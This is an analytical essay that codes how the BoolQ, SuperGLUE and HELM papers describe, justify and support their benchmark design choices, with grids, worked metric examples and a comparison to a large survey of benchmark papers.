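BoolQ describes six of the eight choices, justifies four and supports two with evidence. Liu and colleagues are right that describing is more common than justifying, and that the paper does not prescribe an adaptation method, since its training settings apply only to the authors' own models. But they are too harsh on BoolQ when they write that the benchmarks they examined either do not describe collecting evidence or leave it to future work. BoolQ reports sorting questions by type of inference, withholding half of each item and checking the answer key. All of this evidence concerns yes/no reading comprehension, so it cannot support later uses such as HELM's, which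 included measuring social bias.

### The eight tasks in SuperGLUE

SuperGLUE replaced GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) report in *SuperGLUE* that by July 2019 the best system had scored 88.4 on GLUE, compared with an estimated 87.1 for people. They wanted a harder test of the same ability, which they call general-purpose language understanding.

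In the next table, the last column contains the code for how they justify each metric.

| Task | What the system has to do | Test items | Metric | Reason for the metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 3,245 | Accuracy | C: "Following the original work" |
| CB | Decide whether a text implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither | 250 | Accuracy and F1 | R: "The data is imbalanced" |
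| COPA | Choose the likelier of two causes or effects | 500 | Accuracy | C: "Following the original work" |
| MultiRC | Mark each proposed answer to a question as true or false | 1,800 answers to 166 questions | F1 and exact match | I: "each question can have multiple possible correct answers" |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name in a statement about a news article | About 10,000 | F1 and exact match | I: "multiple different surface forms" |
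| RTE | Decide whether one text implies another | 3,000 | Accuracy | 0: nothing found |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 1,400 | Accuracy | C: "We follow the original work" |
| WSC | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a particular noun | 146 | Accuracy | 0: nothing found |

The figure for RTE comes from Declerck and colleagues. The SuperGLUE paper gives 300, which looks like a misprint, because the human score for RTE is based on 500 test set items.

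### How the authors chose the tasks

Wang and colleagues asked other researchers for proposals and received about 30. They list six criteria for choosing among them.

SuperGLUE required tasks to be too hard for current systems but solvable by most college-educated English speakers. The reason for this criterion is tied to measurement, because a test that systems have already mastered can no longer register progress. SuperGLUE also supports the criterion with evidence from testing BERT and paid crowd workers on candidate tasks. It dropped a paraphrase task because BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%, and a pronoun task because people led BERT by only 94.9 to 91.0.

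Removing tasks that BERT already did well on has a drawback that the SuperGLUE paper does not discuss. Those tasks also test language understanding, so removing them makes the benchmark better at separating systems but less representative of the capability. The large gap between BERT and human performance at launch was also partly a result of this selection.

SuperGLUE favored tasks with simple formats so that researchers would work on general-purpose techniques instead of building a special program for each task. This choice is also R, since a score from special programs would be weak evidence of general ability. The requirement for a suitable license is practical (P), and the requirement for existing training data is discussed under adaptation below.

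"Task substance", the criterion closest to the capability, requires tasks to test the ability to "understand and reason about texts in English". Liu and colleagues object that the paper treats sub-abilities such as causal reasoning as self-evidently relevant to general language understanding. The criterion partly answers this objection by showing that SuperGLUE regards reasoning about text as part of the capability. SuperGLUE also says that its tasks cover words in context, complete sentences, relations between sentences and whole paragraphs. This explains the range of text lengths, but not why the set includes causal reasoning and excludes, say, understanding sarcasm. The link remains implied, so the code is I.

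The SuperGLUE paper justifies some of its tasks and only describes others. It explains that MultiRC questions require facts from several sentences, which is a reason tied to understanding, but it gives no reason for including COPA. It also never defines general language understanding, so a reader cannot check whether the eight tasks cover it. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) similarly objects that the framing of GLUE and SuperGLUE suggests that success on these particular tasks is progress toward a full solution to language understanding.

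### The metrics and the average

Liu and colleagues report that SuperGLUE justifies metrics by appealing to prior work. A phrase to that effect appears for three of the eight tasks: BoolQ, COPA and WiC. The original BoolQ paper, however, gives no argument for using accuracy.

SuperGLUE justifies its choice of metrics for CB. One of the task's three answers is much rarer than the others, so SuperGLUE reports F1, averaged over the three answers, as well as accuracy. F1 is high for an answer only if a system finds most of the cases where that answer applies and is usually right when it gives that answer. A system that always gives the most common answer is right 48.4% of the time. Its F1 is 2 × 0.484 × 1/(0.484 + 1) = 0.652 for that answer and zero for the other two, so its average F1 is 21.7%. SuperGLUE reports both scores for such a system, and they support adding F1, although the paper presents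 them only as a baseline.

Liu and colleagues also give SuperGLUE no credit for its "evaluability" criterion, which requires every task to have an automatic metric that agrees well with human judgments of quality. SuperGLUE rejects some text-generation tasks because their usual metrics fail this requirement, and it cites earlier studies as evidence. This is a good reason for preferring tasks with fixed answers, so it gets its own row in the grid with an R. The three Cs stay because the paper never says how accuracy meets the requirement in each case. A more generous coder could apply the criterion to all eight metrics and record eight justifications instead of one.

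The final SuperGLUE score is the average of the eight task scores. If a task has two metrics, its score is the average of the two. SuperGLUE explains that equal weights were chosen because they were simple and there was no "fair criterion" for weighting the tasks. This explanation is P, since it doesn't connect equal weights with language understanding.

Because SuperGLUE weights its tasks equally, one WSC item counts about 22 times as much as one BoolQ item (WSC has 146 items and BoolQ has 3,245). This affected the paper's main result, in which people averaged 89.8 and its best system, BERT with extra training on related datasets, averaged 71.5. WSC accounts for (100 − 64.3)/8 = 4.5 points of that 18.3-point gap, or about a quarter. The system scored 64.3% on WSC, slightly below the 65.1% it would have earned by always giving the more common answer.

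### Training, submission rules and test items

The SuperGLUE paper allows any method, supplies a standard training set for each task, and sets several limits. For example, systems may not use the unlabeled test items during development or share information between test items. Liu and colleagues say the paper does not specify whether or how systems need to be adapted, but these rules do, so the "described" code changes from "no" to "yes".

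SuperGLUE explains some of its choices more clearly than others. It allows teams only two submissions a day and six a month, "to limit overfitting to the private test data". Without a limit, a team could keep adjusting its system until the test score rose by luck, so the code is R. SuperGLUE requires existing training data to "minimize the risks" of new datasets but does not name the risks, so the code is I with a question mark. The only hint of a reason for leaving the choice of method open is the stated goal of evaluating "any method" that applies to a broad range of tasks.

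That goal weakens the criticism that open methods make scores hard to compare. If the benchmark tests methods, the extra training is part of what researchers want to compare, though it confounds comparisons of the underlying models. In the paper's results, BERT's average rose from 69.0 to 71.5 with the extra training.

Liu and colleagues also say that SuperGLUE uses the existing splits of its datasets without justifying them, which is too general. SuperGLUE changed the split of CB and made a new one for WSC, where no sentence appears in more than one set. In GLUE's version of WSC, sentences from the training set often reappeared in the development set with the opposite answer, so a system that memorized the training set could do far worse than chance. This counts as R for WSC, but the finding stands for most of the other tasks.

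### The completed SuperGLUE grid

"Nothing found" here covers the numbered sections and Appendices A to D.

| Design choice | Described | Justified | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: general language understanding | No: "general-purpose language understanding technologies for English" (1), with no definition | I: "a simple, hard-to-game measure of progress" (1) | No: nothing found |
| Content: abilities tested | Yes: "causal reasoning task" (3.2) | I: "understand and reason about texts in English" (3.1) | No: nothing found |
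| Content: difficulty | Yes: "solvable by most college-educated English speakers" (3.1) | R: GLUE is "no longer a suitable metric for quantifying such progress" (1) | Yes: "nearly 20 point gap between BERT++ and human performance" (5.2) |
| Content: simple formats | Yes: "relatively simple input and output formats" (3.1) | R: "rather than focusing on general-purpose techniques" (D) | No: nothing found |
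| Adaptation: open choice of method | Yes: "no restrictions on the type of methods that may be used" (4) | I: "any method capable of being applied to a broad range" (3.1) | No: nothing found |
| Adaptation: training sets | Yes: "Each task comes with a standardized training set" (4) | I?: "minimize the risks involved in newly-created datasets" (3.1) | No: nothing found |
| Adaptation: submission limit | Yes: "two submissions per day and six submissions per month" (4) | R: "To limit overfitting to the private test data" (4) | No: nothing found |
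| Assembly: WSC | Yes: "no sentences are shared between the training, validation, and test sets" (3.2) | R: "it could perform far below chance" (3.2) | No: nothing found |
| Assembly: most other tasks | No: "different train/validation/test splits from other public versions in some cases" (4) | 0: nothing found | No: nothing found |
| Extraction: rule for all metrics | Yes: "automatic performance metric" (3.1) | R: "corresponds well to human judgments of output quality" (3.1) | No: nothing found for the chosen metrics |
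| Aggregation: equal weights | Yes: "weighing each task equally" (3.3) | P: "Lacking a fair criterion" (3.3) | No: nothing found |

Counting the eight metrics in the task table as separate choices brings the total to 19. The authors describe 17 of these (89%), justify six (32%) and support two (11%). If the six implied reasons also counted, the justified share would rise to 63%, still well below 89%. If the metrics are not counted separately, the authors describe nine of 11 choices and justify five. The authors describe more choices than they justify in each of these counts, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how the coder splits the choices and treats implied reasons.

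Liu and colleagues also found little about who should use these benchmarks and how. The BoolQ paper does not name any intended users. The SuperGLUE paper gives a partial answer when it mentions "machine learning researchers looking to evaluate new application-agnostic methods" in its discussion of earlier work, but it does not say what such a researcher should conclude from a given score.

### The two benchmarks today

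Systems overtook the human baseline on SuperGLUE in less than two years. In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had scored 89.9, against 89.8 for people. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* reports that a Google system also passed the baseline that month. The margin means little, because the human scores are rough estimates. Declerck and colleagues point out that people answered only 100 of BoolQ's test items, or 3%. The human score of 89% on BoolQ has a margin of error of about 6 points.

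Declerck and colleagues also list the five best systems on the leaderboard, which scored between 90.5% and 92.4% on BoolQ. The answer key matched careful readers on about 90% of a small sample, so further gains could come from learning the annotators' habits as easily as from better reading. Many other benchmarks have the same problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that 29 of 60 benchmarks were saturated, meaning that their best systems were near the ceiling and too close together for their scores to distinguish them reliably.

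Researchers no longer use either benchmark to find the strongest system, but they still use BoolQ as a routine check. TensorFlow, a machine-learning software project, lists a public copy with the training and development sets but no test set. This probably explains why *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports 91.3% on 3,270 items, the size of the development set. Anyone can download the answers to those items, so a model may have seen them in training. The small model in *HobbyLM* (2026) scored only 49.8% without any training on the task, about the same as random guessing and well below the score for always answering "yes".

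Recent scores also support the concern about adaptation. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) reports accuracy from 66.9% to 79.0% on 744 BoolQ items, depending on the setup. In the lowest-scoring setup, 17% of the responses were cut off, and only 83% contained an answer that the scoring program could read. If the unreadable responses counted as wrong, about 80% of the readable ones were correct, so nearly all of the 12-point difference came from the test conditions.

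## Applying the rules to the HELM paper

By 2022, language models could attempt a new task from a few examples in a prompt, without further training. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM and used it to compare 30 such models from 12 organizations. The models are long out of date, but the paper is a good test of Liu and colleagues' criticisms because its authors aimed to explain their choices as well as list them.

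### Scenarios and qualities

HELM is made up of scenarios, each combining a task, a language and a domain (the kind of text, who wrote it and when). Answering questions about doctors' clinical notes in English would be one scenario. The 16 core scenarios cover question answering, information retrieval, summarization, sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and miscellaneous text classification. Another 26 target particular skills and risks. Liu and colleagues coded only the core scenarios, and the grid below also covers only those.

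Liang and colleagues worked from the top down. They listed tasks from the program of a 2022 conference on language processing, removed those that did not suit English text models, and kept those they judged user-facing because, they argue, these tasks will account for much of the direct effect of language models on society. They then collected 32 qualities that people want from AI systems from the topics of AI conferences. They dropped every quality they could not measure just by sending text to a model and reading its output, which left seven.

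| Quality | What HELM measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The usual score for the scenario, such as exact match for classification |
| Calibration | Whether a model's probabilities are right, so that about 700 of 1,000 answers with a probability of 0.7 are correct |
| Robustness | The worst result on an item after small changes, such as typos |
| Fairness | Accuracy after changes of dialect, race or gender in the text, and differences in accuracy between groups |
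| Bias | How unevenly a model's outputs mention different groups or link them to stereotyped terms, such as occupations |
| Toxicity | The share of outputs that a separate program, the Perspective API, labels toxic |
| Efficiency | The time, energy and carbon emissions of training and use |

With these lists, a reader can see what HELM leaves out, which is hard to do for SuperGLUE. HELM names medical, financial, educational and customer-service texts among the missing domains, and user experience among the missing qualities. Hospital staff can therefore see that HELM has no clinical scenario.

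The HELM paper also connects the seven qualities to a larger aim, "practical utility". Liang and colleagues argue that accuracy alone does not make a system useful. This is a reason tied to the capability (R), and their results support it. Someone who chose a model by its accuracy would have missed that the third most accurate model on NarrativeQA, which contains questions about books and film scripts, fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the text contained changes such as typos.

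The argument is a reason for HELM to measure more than accuracy, but not a reason to choose these seven qualities. Privacy was among the 32 and surely matters to many users, but measuring it requires knowing how a company built its model. The reason for the final selection is therefore practical (P).

Sixteen scenarios and seven qualities make 112 combinations, and HELM measures 98 of them. Most of the others make no sense, since a model that only chooses between given answers writes nothing that could be toxic. Liang and colleagues left out the rest because they doubted the results would be valid. For instance, they did not add typos to articles that models had to summarize, because it is hard to say how the correct summary should change.

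### Five examples in every prompt

Each prompt contains up to five solved examples, followed by the test item. The examples are the same for every model and every item in a scenario. Liang and colleagues explain that they want to compare language models, not systems built for one task, so they have to control how the models are adapted. SuperGLUE left the method open because it compared methods. Both decisions suit the comparison each paper makes.

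The number five comes from the paper on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, so its code is C for convention. But HELM also tested prompts with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples. One example was clearly better than none in nearly every scenario tried, while further examples did not help consistently. HELM also ran every test with three different sets of examples. For 24 of 28 models, the median gap between the best and worst set was below three percentage points, but the gap could be much larger in a single scenario. One model scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 on the same questions.

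Some of the evidence counts against using the same prompts for every model. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, which model scored higher depended on the format. When the prompt listed all the choices together, a model from Anthropic scored 69.6% and Meta's OPT scored 30.9%. When the models rated each choice separately, with a correction for how likely the choice was on its own, Anthropic's model scored 55.8% and OPT scored 58.6%. Liang and colleagues write that this raises basic questions about whether uniform prompts are fair.

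Evidence against a choice still counts as support in the grid. HELM's prompting experiments are therefore another exception to Liu and colleagues' claim that the papers either lack evidence or leave it to future work.

### The 1,000 items

HELM uses at most 1,000 test items per dataset. Liu and colleagues found no description of how HELM selects them, and HELM's 12 numbered sections contain none. Another team could not repeat the selection from this information, so the code for "described" is "no".

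Liang and colleagues don't give a reason for the 1,000-item limit either. A coder might guess that it was cost, which is their reason for using only three sets of examples. They warn that both limits may leave some of their findings statistically insignificant. They also published all the prompts and responses, so a reader can find out which items they used. That would fill part of the gap in a second column for linked sources, though it doesn't show how they picked the items.

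### Scores without a final score

HELM gives each model a table of results by scenario and quality, with no overall score. Liang and colleagues argue that a single number would hide the trade-offs. For example, a company that wants to run a model on phones should give more weight to efficiency than others would. This is a good reason (R) for keeping the results separate.

The HELM paper says it leaves combining results into one number, even one number per quality, to future work. But it also publishes win rates, which combine a model's results into one number per quality. A model's win rate for accuracy is the share of its comparisons with other models, across the core scenarios, in which it was more accurate. The paper explains how to read a win rate but not why it is a good summary, so the code for justification is 0.

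The choice matters because a win rate ignores the size of a lead. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the best model scored 81.5% and the next 81.1%. With 1,000 items, that is a difference of four answers, which another selection of items could easily reverse. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the best model led by about 26 points, but each of these leads counts as one win.

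A win rate also depends on which other models are compared, so adding a model can change how two others rank even if their scores stay the same. Suppose model A scores 90% in one scenario and 60% in another, while model B scores 80% and 62%. Each wins once, so both have a win rate of 50%. If model C is added with scores of 85% and 50%, model A wins three of its four comparisons and rises to 75%, while model B wins two of four and stays at 50%.

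### Definitions, default metrics and intended use

Liu and colleagues correctly object that HELM confuses accuracy with the metrics used to measure it. The paper defines accuracy as an "umbrella term for the standard accuracy-like metric for each scenario". These metrics include exact match for classification, word overlap for question answering, and ROUGE for summarization, which counts the words or phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. If accuracy is whatever these metrics measure, no experiment could show that a metric measures it badly. Defining an accurate summary as one that contains the main points of the article and no errors would make such an experiment possible.

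The criticism of ROUGE-2, the version that counts pairs of neighboring words, also holds. Liu and colleagues quote HELM's description of it as "the default accuracy metric" for the two summarization datasets, which is a C. Liang and colleagues report that ROUGE scores were much lower than their own judgments of the summaries, and that automatic metrics largely missed the differences in quality they saw. This is evidence against ROUGE-2, but the paper doesn't say how many summaries they judged or how. Under the rule for ambiguous passages, the code for evidence is "no" with a question mark.

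The same part of the paper contains a better example. HELM also measures whether the article supports everything in the summary. It chose metrics for this because they had agreed well with human ratings in two earlier studies, and it cites a third study that found weaknesses in some metrics of this kind. The paragraph gives a relevant reason for the choice, evidence for that reason and a warning about the metrics.

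Liu and colleagues also criticize HELM for treating fairness, bias and toxicity as measurable without knowledge of the social context. HELM's text supports this criticism. The paper sorts its 32 qualities by what one needs to know to measure them, and places these three among those that don't require knowledge of the social context. But elsewhere it calls fairness and similar qualities "complex and contested social constructs" and says that toxicity is easier to judge with context that HELM lacks.

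The last general criticism is that users must decide what HELM is for. Liang and colleagues tell practitioners to prioritize the scenarios and qualities that match their own use. Stanford CRFM, the research center behind HELM, published a launch announcement, *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022), that calls the benchmark a "map for the world of language models". A map can serve many purposes, so it seems reasonable to leave the selection to users. The HELM paper is also clear that it evaluates any model that takes in text and returns text. However, it says little about what a user should conclude from a particular result. For example, it doesn't tell a company whether a bias score of 0.3 is a reason to reject a model.

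### How HELM turns names into a bias score

Liang and colleagues define social bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice". One of their measures, demographic representation, counts the words in a model's outputs that refer to different groups. According to Liu and colleagues, the groups for racial bias are White, Hispanic and Asian, and the Hispanic word list includes the surnames Gomez and Martinez. HELM compares the groups' shares of these words with a uniform distribution, in which all shares are equal.

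Suppose that a model's outputs contain 20 words from the three lists.

| Group | Words | Share | Equal share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12 | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.267 |
| Hispanic | 6 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.033 |
| Asian | 2 | 0.100 | 0.333 | 0.233 |

The differences add up to 0.533. HELM's worked example for gender halves the sum, which here gives a score of 0.267. A score of 0 means that the model mentioned all three groups equally often. The highest possible score is 0.667, which occurs when every word comes from one list and the differences are 0.667, 0.333 and 0.333.

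This maximum helps to interpret one of HELM's results. On NarrativeQA, all but three models had a racial representation score of exactly 0.667. Apparently, each of them used words from only one of the three lists. Liang and colleagues add that the models rarely used any of the listed words in this scenario. Since the score depends only on shares, a model whose only listed word was "Martinez" would get the same score whether it wrote the name once or 1,000 times. A score of 0.667 could therefore reflect a strong bias or just one use of a name.

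Liu and colleagues accept that the paper describes the groups and word lists well, but object that it hardly justifies them. The word lists draw on earlier research, which is a reason from convention. The choice of groups has more serious consequences, because Liang and colleagues want the measure to detect the "erasure" of groups, and with only these three it cannot detect the erasure of Black people.

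The uniform distribution also needs a reason. If the model in the example were summarizing news articles that contained 12 White, 6 Hispanic and 2 Asian names, a summary that kept every name would score 0.267. Measured against the articles instead of equal shares, it would score 0. Equal shares might suit a model that invents characters for stories, where no source determines the names. Liang and colleagues say that their formula allows other references, and they suggest controlling for bias in the source documents in future work on summaries. They do not explain why equal shares are the right starting point.

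"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" is open about the lack of evidence, stating that "the validity of our measures has largely not been verified". This admission is useful to a reader, but under the coding rules it is still a "no" for support.

HELM's targeted scenarios include a second measure of bias, BBQ, which is a set of questions written to reveal social bias. Liang and colleagues chose it over two older datasets because earlier research had found serious flaws in them. In the core scenarios, bias was low on average and similar across models. On BBQ, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions followed common social prejudices. The two measures concern different behavior, so they need not agree, but a user who looked only at the core scores would have missed the difference between those three models and the rest.

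### One dataset, several purposes

HELM measures all seven qualities with BoolQ, a test of inference that SuperGLUE had already reused. Each new use of the same questions depends on a new assumption about them.

| Use of BoolQ | What the authors need to show | What they give |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from text (BoolQ) | The questions require inference | R, with evidence |
| General language understanding (SuperGLUE) | Answering them reflects part of a wider ability | I, an implied link |
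| Robustness (HELM) | Altered questions show whether a model responds to changes in meaning | R |
| Social bias (HELM) | The answers reveal how a model treats different groups | 0 |

HELM adds BoolQ because it comes with a contrast set, which is a good reason to use it for robustness. A contrast set contains items that people have edited slightly, and in the ones HELM uses, the edit changes the correct answer. A model that reads carefully should change its answer too. One model got 55% of the original questions right but scored only 3.6% for robustness. A model that gave the same answer whatever the text said would score about this low, because it would be wrong either before or after the edit.

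That is not a reason to use BoolQ to measure social bias, and Liu and colleagues found no other reason. But they overlook a general argument from Liang and colleagues, who want to measure bias in the situations where people will use the models, because several studies have questioned whether special bias tests predict how models behave in practice. This reason is relevant and has some evidence behind it, and it applies well to summaries and stories.

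The bias measure does not carry over to BoolQ, because the right response to a BoolQ question is "yes" or "no". A model that answers in this format never mentions a demographic group, so there are no words to count and the shares in the formula become 0/0, which is undefined. The measure can give a result only when a model ignores the format. The HELM paper nevertheless lists bias among the qualities measured on BoolQ. To justify this, it would have to explain why those stray words are informative and report how many there were. Toxicity has the same problem on BoolQ, because "yes" and "no" are not toxic.

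### The completed HELM grid

The grid uses the October 2023 revision of *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, but the page numbers that Liu and colleagues cite match the December 2022 version. "Nothing found" refers to Sections 1 to 12. The phrase about ROUGE-2 comes from the appendix on metrics and is given here as Liu and colleagues quote it.

| Design choice | Described | Justified | Supported |
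|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: more than accuracy | Yes: "we measure all 7 categories of metrics" (1.1) | R: "accuracy is often not sufficient for a system to be useful/desirable" (4.1) | Yes: "precipitously drops from 72.6% standard accuracy" (1.2) |
| Capability: these seven qualities | Yes: "we simply take all desiderata that satisfy our conditions" (4.2) | P: "reflects what is feasible" (10.2) | No: nothing found |
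| Capability: meaning of accuracy | No: "umbrella term for the standard accuracy-like metric" (4.3) | 0: nothing found | No: nothing found |
| Content: user-facing tasks | Yes: "we elect to prioritize user-facing tasks" (3.2) | R: "much of the direct social impact of language models" (3.2) | No: nothing found |
| Content: BoolQ for robustness | Yes: "a collection of binary yes/no questions" (3.3) | R: "due to the available contrast set" (3.3) | No: nothing found |
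| Content: bias in ordinary uses | Yes: "the same contexts where we expect to deploy models" (1.1) | R: "most directly useful for measuring the bias-related harms" (5.6) | Yes: validity of other tests "has been questioned in several works" (5.6) |
| Content: BoolQ for bias | Yes: "for all core scenarios involving text generation" (4.7) | 0: nothing found | No: nothing found |
| Adaptation: same method for all models | Yes: "we adapt all language models through few-shot prompting" (1.1) | R: "in order to meaningfully compare different LMs" (1) | Yes, against: "current models differ in what prompting decisions would maximize accuracy" (1.2) |
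| Adaptation: five examples | Yes: "with 5 in-context examples" (7) | C: "We follow Brown et al. (2020)" (7) | Yes: "we do not see consistent benefits" from more (8.2) |
| Assembly: up to 1,000 items | No: "1000 instances instead of the full validation/test set" (11.2) | 0: nothing found | No: nothing found |
| Extraction: ROUGE-2 | Yes: "the ROUGE score for summarization" (4.3) | C: "the default accuracy metric" (appendix) | No?: "largely fail to discriminate differences we observed in model quality" (1.2) |
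| Extraction: whether the article supports the summary | Yes: "reference-free evaluation metrics" (3.5) | R: "high correlations with human scores for faithfulness" (3.5) | Yes: "have been shown", with two studies (3.5) |
| Extraction: Perspective API for toxicity | Yes: "we use the Perspective API" (4.8) | R: "extensive testing and clear measurement of its limitations" (4.8) | Yes: "extensive analyses", with studies (4.8) |
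| Extraction: groups and word lists | Yes: "words signifying a demographic group" (4.7) | C: "drawing on prior work" (4.7) | No: "has largely not been verified" (10.2) |
| Aggregation: equal shares as the reference | Yes: "all groups being mentioned or associated with equally" (4.7) | 0: nothing found | No: nothing found |
| Aggregation: no overall score | Yes: "score matrix of scenarios × metrics" (11.3) | R: "necessary to capture the complexity of the artifacts we characterize" (11.3) | No: nothing found |
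| Aggregation: win rates | Yes: "the fraction of head-to-head comparisons" (8.1) | 0: nothing found | No: nothing found |

Liang and colleagues preferred the Perspective API to newer programs that might be better because researchers had already studied its mistakes. This reason concerns the quality of the measurement, since known errors are easier to allow for than unknown ones. That supports the code for this choice, which may look generous because the reason is not a claim that the API detects toxicity well.

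These codes apply only to the paper. HELM's creators planned to keep updating the benchmark, and any release that changes the datasets or the method for combining scores would need a new grid.

### The three papers compared

The next table adds up the codes for all three papers. "Justified" counts only reasons tied to the capability.

| Paper | Choices | Described | Justified | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
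| BoolQ | 8 | 6 (75%) | 4 (50%) | 2 (25%) |
| SuperGLUE | 19 | 17 (89%) | 6 (32%) | 2 (11%) |
| HELM | 17 | 15 (88%) | 8 (47%) | 6 (35%) |
| All three | 44 | 38 (86%) | 18 (41%) | 10 (23%) |

The table is consistent with Liu and colleagues' claim that each paper describes more of its choices than it justifies. The reporting gaps are 25, 58 and 41 percentage points. Counting the six implied reasons in SuperGLUE as justifications would raise the total from 18 to 24, or 55%, still far below 86%.

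Their other conclusion, that evidence is rare, fits SuperGLUE much better than HELM. HELM offers evidence for about a third of the choices in the grid, or seven of 17 if its remarks on ROUGE-2 count. However, the rows are not a random sample of HELM's choices. They include the choices that HELM explains best and those that Liu and colleagues criticized, and they leave out most of the individual datasets. Adding a row for every dataset and metric could change the percentages a great deal.

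The unit of counting matters even more. Suppose a coder gives a paper credit for a whole component, such as content or adaptation, if it justifies at least one choice there. BoolQ then describes four of the six components and justifies three, SuperGLUE describes five and justifies four, and HELM describes five and justifies five. HELM's gap between describing and justifying disappears because one justified choice is enough for a component to count, even if other choices in it are unexplained. For example, HELM would get credit for its reason for using the contrast set, even though it doesn't explain its use of BoolQ for bias.

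In the grids, the three papers give a reason tied to the capability for 18 choices and offer evidence on nine of these. They offer evidence on only one of the other 26 choices, the number of examples in HELM's prompts. With so few papers this may be a coincidence, but it makes sense that authors who have said why a choice should work are more likely to check whether it does.

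## Counting the gap across many papers

The grids for BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM cover only three papers. To compare them with larger surveys, an auditor has to summarize each grid in a few numbers. Several teams have surveyed dozens or hundreds of papers, but they asked different questions from those in the grids. Some of their percentages measure whether papers give reasons or evidence for their choices, while others measure only whether papers describe them.

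### Formulas for the reporting gap

Suppose a paper has *n* design choices, not counting any marked N/A. Its authors describe *d* of them, justify *j* and support *s*. The shares are:

- described: *D* = *d*/*n*
- justified: *J* = *j*/*n*
- supported: *S* = *s*/*n*

The reporting gap is *D* − *J*, in percentage points. The ratio *J*/*D* is the share of described choices that also come with a reason, provided that the authors described every choice they justified, as they did in all three grids. Only code R counts toward *J*.

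| Paper | *n* | *D* | *J* | *S* | *D* − *J* | *J*/*D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 8 | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25 points | 0.67 |
| SuperGLUE | 19 | 89% | 32% | 11% | 58 points | 0.35 |
| HELM | 17 | 88% | 47% | 35% | 41 points | 0.53 |
| All choices | 44 | 86% | 41% | 23% | 45 points | 0.47 |

BoolQ has the smallest gap partly because it describes less. It gives no rules for adapting later systems and says too little about how the test items were chosen. If it had described both without justifying either, *D* would be 100%, the gap would be 50 points and the ratio 0.50. Both measures would look worse although the paper had become more informative, and HELM would then have the smallest gap. A paper that describes only two of its ten choices and justifies the same two has no gap. An auditor should therefore always report *D* and *J* next to the gap.

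The last row adds up the choices from all the papers, so SuperGLUE, whose grid has the most rows, influences it most. The average of the three separate gaps is 41 points, not 45. The average usually describes a typical paper better, because a paper doesn't count for more when a coder splits its choices more finely.

We can't infer much about other papers from either figure. The three gaps have a standard deviation of 16.4 points, so the standard error of their average is 16.4/√3, or about 9.5 points. With only three observations, the 95% margin of error is 4.3 times the standard error, or about 41 points. Even if someone had picked the papers at random, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap in the whole population would run from about 0 to 82 points. With 100 papers and the same spread, the margin would shrink to about 3 points.

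### How Bean and colleagues chose their papers

The review by Bean and colleagues is the largest of the surveys. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three on machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three on language processing (2020 to 2024). A keyword search kept the 2,189 papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" (large language model) or "language model". Only 14 of these date from 2018 or 2019, so the review provides little evidence about the period of BoolQ and SuperGLUE.

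GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened the titles and abstracts. It removed 1,251 papers that did not introduce a benchmark, 92 that needed audio, video or other formats besides text and images, and 324 whose main contribution was not a benchmark. A team of 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 papers and kept 445.

To check the automatic filter, Bean and colleagues sorted 50 of the 2,189 papers by hand. The filter had kept eight of the nine relevant papers and two irrelevant ones. If it missed one in nine relevant papers across the full set, about 55 relevant papers never reached a reviewer. Nine papers are too few to estimate this rate well, but an error of that size would hardly change the percentages unless the missing papers were very unusual.

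The choice of papers probably matters more. The filter removed papers in which the benchmark was a side product, leaving those with the most room to explain their design. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, as Bean and colleagues acknowledge. The share of all benchmark developers who explain their choices may therefore be lower than the share in the review.

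One expert coded each paper by answering the questions in a codebook. A second person sorted the answers into a simplified list of categories, and the first expert checked the result. Two experts separately answered the questions for 46 randomly selected papers, and their agreement was moderate overall.

### What the main percentages measure

Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers define the capability they measure, 53.4% present evidence for the validity of their benchmark, and 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The difference of about 25 points between the first two figures does not measure the gap between *D* and *J*, because the first figure concerns a single design choice, the definition of the capability, while the second concerns the benchmark as a whole.

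The difference matters for the same reason as in the count of HELM's components, where one justified choice was enough. Suppose 100 papers make ten design choices each, and 53 of them justify one choice while the other 47 justify none. Then 53% of the papers contain a justification, but *J* is only 5.3%. If the 53 papers justified all ten choices, *J* would be 53%, but the review's percentage would be the same.

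It is also unclear whether the 53.4% refers to reasons or to evidence. The results section says that these papers "presented evidence" for validity, the recommendations that they "justify" it, and the discussion that they "discuss" it. The codebook question is whether the authors "directly address the question of construct validity", which is the weakest of these requirements. HELM would presumably get a "yes" for stating that nobody had verified most of its measures, although that admission counts as a "no" for support in the grid. Conversely, a paper can contain evidence without discussing validity in general, as BoolQ does when it sorts its questions by the reasoning they require.

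Two examples from the review suggest that many of the "yes" answers were given for stated reasons. One team used real-world tasks to make the problems resemble actual programming work, and another suggested that its design captured users' intentions better. Both would get an R for justification in the grid, but neither would count as support unless the claim was tested.

The 16.0% figure concerns only evidence about whether a result could be due to chance. An error bar can support a choice in the assembly module by showing that a benchmark has enough items to distinguish two systems, but it can't show that the items measure the right capability.

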